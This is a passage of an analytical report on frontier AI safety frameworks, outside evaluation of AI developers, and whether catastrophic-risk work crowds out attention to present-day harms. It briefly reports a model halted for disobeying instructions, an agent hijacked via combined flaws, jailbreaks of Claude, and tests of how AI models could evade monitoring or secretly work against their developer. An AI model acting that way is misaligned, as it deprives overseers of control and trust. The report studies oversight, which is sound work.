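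People who fear catastrophe have reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing through different reasoning. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A test can itself do damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. More evaluation is not an answer for systems that cannot be tested safely, so a government would have to decide on other grounds whether to allow them.

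Gebru and Torres are therefore right that no existing test can show that a general-purpose model is safe across all its uses, though evaluators do not generally claim otherwise. But their argument does not show that the tests are useless, or that developers should stop running them while general-purpose models are on sale. It does count against developers that treat good results on a few named dangers as proof that their products are safe, and against officials who accept those results as proof.

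## What the frameworks oblige a developer to do

Good test results cannot certify a general-purpose model as safe, so much depends on what the developer has promised to do about bad ones. Critics say developers promise very little in their frameworks, and going by the wording, the critics are mostly right. It is harder to judge whether the promises have changed what developers do, because companies have also held models back when their frameworks did not appear to require it.

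### Scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, measured twelve frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups that count equally: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for this work. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

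Anthropic's score of 34% measures how fully and firmly its framework describes the practices SaferAI was looking for, not how much of the danger the company prevents. A framework gets nothing on a criterion it leaves out, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". SaferAI did not examine what companies do internally, so a careful company scores badly if its document is thin, and a company can score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI also did not judge whether companies had set their thresholds in the right place.

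Cohere's result is a little surprising, because its framework comes closest to what critics of narrow scope want. But SaferAI's criteria concern catastrophic risks, and Cohere declines to cover AI that copies itself because it considers research on the danger still immature. NVIDIA, the other company that lists discrimination, scored 16%. Some narrow frameworks are evidently firmer than broader ones, and none of the twelve is both broad and firm.

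The researchers caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. This suggests that the field's age is only part of the explanation.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every best current provision |
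|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The excuse is weakest for responsibility and oversight. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks do not provide for an internal audit. The excuse is more convincing for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined reach only 39%, probably because nobody yet has a good way to estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

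The 54% may be somewhat optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise. But the frameworks are not uniformly vague. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. They mainly lack anyone independent who could stop executives from making a bad decision.

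### What OpenAI's framework allows

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by how strongly each one binds OpenAI's decision-makers. A provision "demands" an action if they cannot avoid it and "requests" the action if they can. A provision can also encourage, discourage, allow or refuse something.

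The Preparedness Framework requests systematic tests for only a few of the 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT, mainly those involving weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. It requires no tests, and it permits tests for the other risks, including discrimination, without requesting them. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that it encourages OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

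That last conclusion rests partly on a provision about the internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can decide without waiting for its advice. The same person appoints the group's members and decides how much money and staff the work gets. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Coggins and colleagues discount this check on the grounds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the committee. Their evidence is an announcement from May 2024, but OpenAI said that September that Altman had left the committee. The board's check is thus more independent than they suggest, although the committee has to overrule a decision that the chief executive may already have made.

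Another provision lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities there. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose a rival's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could argue that people who want dangerous help will go to the rival, and could then lower its own standard to anything above 50%.

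Coggins and colleagues are strict in places, as when they note that the framework is materially just a PDF file. By that standard, no company policy could demand anything. Their claim about "medium" abilities is also debatable, since OpenAI dropped the label because it had never led to any action, which is closer to permitting those abilities than encouraging them.

California's SB 53 has since given the wording more force, but a company that uses its framework's exceptions still complies with the framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, expressly permits Altman to release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

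### The White House commitments and the 2026 grades

Developers had made public promises before most of them had frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were broader than most frameworks and included research on bias and privacy as well as tests for weapons risks.

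In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models and whether it took steps to protect children. They looked for the answers in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

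These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they may have had good reason to keep security arrangements secret. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had already used outside red-teamers on GPT-4, which it released four months before signing. The government could have found out more by asking each company what it had done differently, but it set up no way of checking. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it.

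By the summer of 2026 the leading companies had published and revised much fuller documents, and the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of outside experts to grade them. Anthropic's framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no frameworks, failed. The grades are only partly independent of SaferAI's scores, because the experts made their own judgements but worked from SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence.

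The panel was most concerned about whether the promises would last. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute had campaigned for a pause, so it was bound to take the loss of such pledges seriously, but anyone can confirm the changes by comparing successive versions of the documents.

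### How companies revised their promises

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because the company had started the practice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says in it that it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone.

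In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

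Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a serious argument, but the policy also states that the situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew its promise before competition had forced the company to choose whether to keep it.

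Version 3 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for and in which a promise to stop would be hardest to keep.

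Anthropic must now publish safety goals, report on its progress toward them, and issue a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some of them now think no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

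Other developers have loosened their wording with less explanation. SaferAI found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places. An earlier draft of xAI's framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 scored above those thresholds on cyberattack tests. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It now refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

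Google DeepMind's newer version also allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors have already created. Meta's threshold has a similar effect, because it applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, since a second source of dangerous help adds less danger than the first. But every company can use it after the first release, so the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival's level would slow this decline in standards but not prevent it.

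Some revisions may simply correct mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its staff to rush. A revision in May 2025 is harder to assess. In the same month that Anthropic first put its security standard into practice, it narrowed the standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a stolen copy of a model was a less likely route. That may well be right, but a company that could not meet the standard would also have had a reason to narrow it.

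### Whether an imperfect commitment is better than none

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defended early commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He accepted that the first ones would have imperfect tests and thresholds that might prove wrong. He thought companies should adopt them anyway and improve them through use, because the danger might arrive before the science matured. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

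The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, objects that such policies imply a confidence nobody is entitled to. A company that promises to stop when its tests reveal a danger assumes that the tests will reveal it in time and that the company will know which safeguards are enough. In 2023, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also made a version of the burden-of-proof argument used by campaigners for a ban. He complained that even the most conscientious developers give only vague conditions for stopping.

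Both arguments have gained some support since then. Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which is close to what MIRI predicted. But Anthropic also reports that its policy pushed it to develop better safeguards, as Karnofsky had hoped. To comply with its own standard, the company built classifiers that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of protections into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is more credible than most such accounts because Anthropic had published the requirement beforehand.

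Karnofsky's argument depends on companies revising their commitments based on what they learn. The revisions of 2025 and 2026 reflect both learning and competitive pressure, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of each. But they know that Anthropic changed its position only because it had published a commitment.

### When developers held models back

Developers have not always released what they built, which makes the charge that frameworks are empty harder to accept. But their reasons for holding back vary.

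Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release is probably the best-known case. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human help, for as little as $50 a run. Yet Anthropic's framework does not seem to explain the decision. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 has rows for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems, and for AI that automates research, but none for cyberattack.

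Government pressure does not explain it well either, since the order that made Anthropic withdraw two later models came only in June. Anthropic may have thought the model too dangerous to sell to everyone. It also had commercial reasons to be careful, because an attack on its customers with its own product could have cost it a lot in lawsuits and lost business.

A developer can restrict a model and still earn revenue from it. In November Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for. This protects the public from some misuse and lets the company sell the less restricted version to customers who need it.

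OpenAI's restraint in 2026 was largely a response to events. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

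A framework may have helped in that case by giving the researchers a recognised way to object. But the halt also came one day before the heads of the leading companies signed their agreement at the White House, and launching a model that disobeyed instructions then would have been awkward. OpenAI's statements don't show which mattered more.

Anthropic had also announced some temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify and that applied to all the leading developers, and he said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

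On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks. The company would begin training its next major model in January instead of November, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees would move from advancing the models to safety projects. The delay did not affect the models already on sale.

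Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By that account, no model had crossed a threshold that required a delay. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified in its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the November delay looks like a use of that freedom. No law required the delay either, although Anthropic had reason to show restraint while politicians were proposing to regulate or even ban the most advanced systems.

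Delaying the model could help or hurt Anthropic commercially. The company may lose customers to rivals, but a reputation for caution helps it with some buyers, and it could afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion from its share offering eleven days before the announcement. Transferring so many engineers would be an expensive way to get publicity, which is a cynical explanation for the delay.

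The delay binds only Anthropic, so it may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI if other developers do not also delay. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He was asking governments to apply to all developers much the same rule that Anthropic had applied to itself until February.

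## What developers do when outside evaluators report a hazard

When Anthropic and OpenAI delayed models in 2026, each company made the decision itself. Outside evaluators can only report what they find, and the developer decides whether to delay the model, repair it, or do nothing.

Stephen Casper of Harvard's Belfer Center and three colleagues tried to measure how often developers act on hazards reported by outsiders. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, they found no adequate response on the public record for 86% of the significant hazards reported. They conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently.

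### How the study counted responses

Casper and his colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports. Some findings call for no action, such as a finding that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, so the researchers kept only those that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what could be a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

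They then looked for the company's response to each of the 179 findings. They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was in proportion to the hazard. The company also had to have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the evaluation. Companies met all these criteria for 25 of the findings.

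Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case involved binding action.

In July 2025, specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI patched the flaws within one business day, as TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports, and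 publicly credited CAISI with finding them. The case illustrates what would count as a response, but it was an easy one because a patch costs little and did not require OpenAI to withdraw the product.

In November 2024, a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes found that jailbreaks could get an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was pleased to have taken part, but the statement in FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* mentions no fix. Six months later, Anthropic put into effect classifiers for weapons questions, which may well have closed some of the gaps. But if the company never linked them to the institutes' finding, they would not count as a response under the study's definition.

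### How much the 86% can bear

Fixes that nobody announced or credited could therefore make up a good part of the 154. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers, and crediting an outsider amounts to admitting that the company's own staff missed the problem. But at least 65 of the 154 would have to be silent fixes for developers to have acted on more than half of the 179 findings.

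A developer may also have good reason not to respond. It cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and it may sensibly ignore a flaw in a model it is about to retire. Other responses fall outside the definition. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates AI research, and expected the company to revise the public text in line with the review. That revision would improve Anthropic's argument without adding a safeguard.

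Because the study relies on published reports, it leaves out hazards that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed before anyone published, as well as hazards that an evaluator had to keep confidential and the developer ignored. Nobody knows which group is larger. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests came two months after the August cut-off, so it is not in the data. Casper has co-written several proposals for stronger outside assessment, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the coding.

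Despite these reservations, the study is the best evidence so far for the charge that bad results seldom have visible consequences. Even if silent fixes explain most of the gap, outsiders cannot tell whether a company fixed a hazard or ignored it, and lawmakers reassured by outside testing cannot check whether it leads to fixes.

The study is much weaker evidence about present-day harms. The researchers selected hazards by the standards of developers' own frameworks, most of which omit discrimination and sexual abuse imagery. This makes the low figure more awkward for developers, who cannot object that the findings fell outside their frameworks. But the figure does not show how they respond to reports of bias. They might respond faster to harms that millions of users can see, as OpenAI did when an update made ChatGPT flatter people.

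### What makes an evaluator dependent

An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to examine a system, publish findings or return the next year has little leverage if the developer does nothing about a reported hazard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This lets developers influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

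*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Even the investigators OpenAI invited in after the break-in at Hugging Face had only two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

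Outside evaluators can also depend on developers for money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The figures cover only disclosed funding, so they may understate this dependence.

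Confidentiality is easier to justify than the other restrictions, because details of a flaw can help attackers and an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. But it also makes a developer's response hard to check. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI responded publicly and credited the evaluators. It told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when the summary came out in October.

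### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Negotiations were difficult at first. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open.

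Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, differ considerably from OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff; Amodei has committed to an ongoing arrangement | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
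| Subject | Anthropic's level of risk, incidents and practices | A separate, limited subject for each assessor |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and tools; no access to the company's internal messaging on Slack |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
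| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's limits on conversations could matter a good deal, because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but cannot publish the engineer's account. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;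 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The subjects are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this resembles contract work more than an inspection. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

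Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make other employees hesitate to talk to an assessor.

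OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI may not demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger, but they apply in full only to METR. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, but Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it. It also withholds its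 model architecture from METR, partly because METR's staff may work with competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An evaluator that served only one developer might see more, but it would depend more on that developer.

Both sets of terms mainly cover what evaluators may see and publish. They largely leave the developer to decide what to do about a finding.

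### From access to auditing

Supporters answer that these are pilots, and that developers and evaluators have to start somewhere. The early pilots did find problems. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's programme because it involves credible groups and because he thought the company had started it voluntarily. ITPro instead attributes the programme to political pressure.

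*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January before either company had made its promise, gives the fullest description of where such pilots might lead. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best practice at the time was at level 1. The paper sets level 2, which gives auditors more non-public information and a view of the whole company, as a near-term goal for leading developers, and treats levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. By that measure, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a step toward level 2, whereas OpenAI's separate projects do not together provide a view of the whole company.

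Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to use standard terms so that they cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Their audits would cover some present-day harms that most frameworks leave out, including addiction to AI and AI helping users to harm themselves. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the co-authors, and their organisations would gain work if auditing became normal.

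Developers have described a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that third-party assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". OpenAI lists fostering trust in its evaluations and safeguards among its aims in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Critics who suspect that testing exists to make companies look responsible could cite this wording, although a company with good safeguards would also want people to trust them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, because a company that chooses which claims are checked can have accurate ones confirmed and leave its weak points unexamined.

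The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection. An evaluator can have a desk and a company laptop and still be unable to answer the important question, as the Hugging Face investigators found when they could not query the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But this is an argument for both better methods and access, because the investigators would have learned even less without access.

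Some proposals would require developers to respond to evaluators' findings, since good evidence has no effect if it is ignored. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then report on its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and then to a government agency if that failed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full report, including confidential material, to both the company and a body that oversees the evaluators, so that someone outside the company knows what the company needs to correct.

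Under such rules, OpenAI would have had to state publicly what it would do about the weaknesses METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. The evaluators would have stayed or returned to check the patches, and OpenAI's board committee on safety would have heard about any serious weakness that remained. But the rules would not have forced OpenAI to fix the weaknesses. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on frameworks. But a company whose framework demands little can still pass the audit.

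### What a bank examiner can do

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is what happens after an examiner finds a problem.

Federal law gives examiners of American national banks the right to inspect all of a bank's affairs without an invitation. If they find that a bank has no reliable way to detect fraud by its own staff, they report this to the board and require a plan to correct it. If the bank does too little, the regulator can order it to stop the unsafe practice and repair the damage. The regulator can also fine the bank, remove the executives responsible, and go to court to enforce the order.

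An inspector can have power over a company that pays for the inspection. National banks pay fees that fund their regulator, but a bank cannot choose its examiner, narrow the questions or refuse the visit. Examination reports are normally confidential, so the examiner's power does not depend on publicity. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can publish its conclusions but cannot order the company to change anything.

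Legal powers are useful only if the regulator uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

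## Whether attention to catastrophic risk takes effort from present-day harms

The crowding-out criticism is that evaluations and frameworks make harms such as discrimination and abuse worse by drawing away attention, money and staff. Hanna and Bender, for instance, argued in Scientific American in 2023 that companies use pseudoscientific research reports to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. This criticism is separate from the claim that evaluations and frameworks are weak, since they could be weak without making those harms worse.

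This criticism combines claims about what the public worries about, what researchers study, what companies pay for and what governments prioritize. Each claim needs to be tested separately against a world in which fewer people feared catastrophe, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, voters can worry about bias as much as ever while a ministry stops working on it.

### Public concern

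Researchers can directly test whether warnings of catastrophe change how much people worry about present-day harms by showing such warnings to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments of this kind between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

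One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms to society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the average ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

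| Rating | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected their results for testing so many, since a few would look significant by chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment did not reproduce it, although it had more participants (4,800) and asked each of them about every outcome instead of one picked at random. The June figures suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants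 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give every risk the top rating on the main questions, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, accepts the finding for individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

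### Research

If concern about catastrophe had pushed out research on present-day harms, that research would probably have shrunk or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Publication records can show only whether it shrank.

Ethics research at ten leading conferences grew between 2020 and 2025, although safety research grew faster and overtook it. Silva and Oduro had language models classify the 69,290 papers these conferences accepted in that period, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, but their share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0% because the conferences almost tripled in size.

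Silva and Oduro do describe one decline. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, which publish most of the papers, they write that ethics "fell to 4.2%" in 2025. This was probably a fall from a peak a year or two earlier, because their totals suggest a share of only about 3% in 2020. (About 85% of the papers at the three ethics conferences counted as ethics. If that was also true in 2020, some 200 of that year's 318 ethics papers appeared at the other conferences, among roughly 6,800 papers.)

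The two groups of papers differ much more in content. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The definitions produce part of this gap. The language model assigned each paper to exactly one class. Ethics meant research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and safety meant research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems. A paper on social bias in a language model counted as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. When the model then recorded whether a paper mentioned social harm, a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count. Under these rules, ethics papers were bound to mention social harm more often. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem for their findings on race, which they call partly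 true by construction.

Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others report that toxic-language filters, or the training meant to make models behave well, work badly for speakers of African American English. So even when a safety measure harms people, researchers tend to treat the harm as a matter for ethics. This shows a division between the two fields, but not that either drew effort away from the other.

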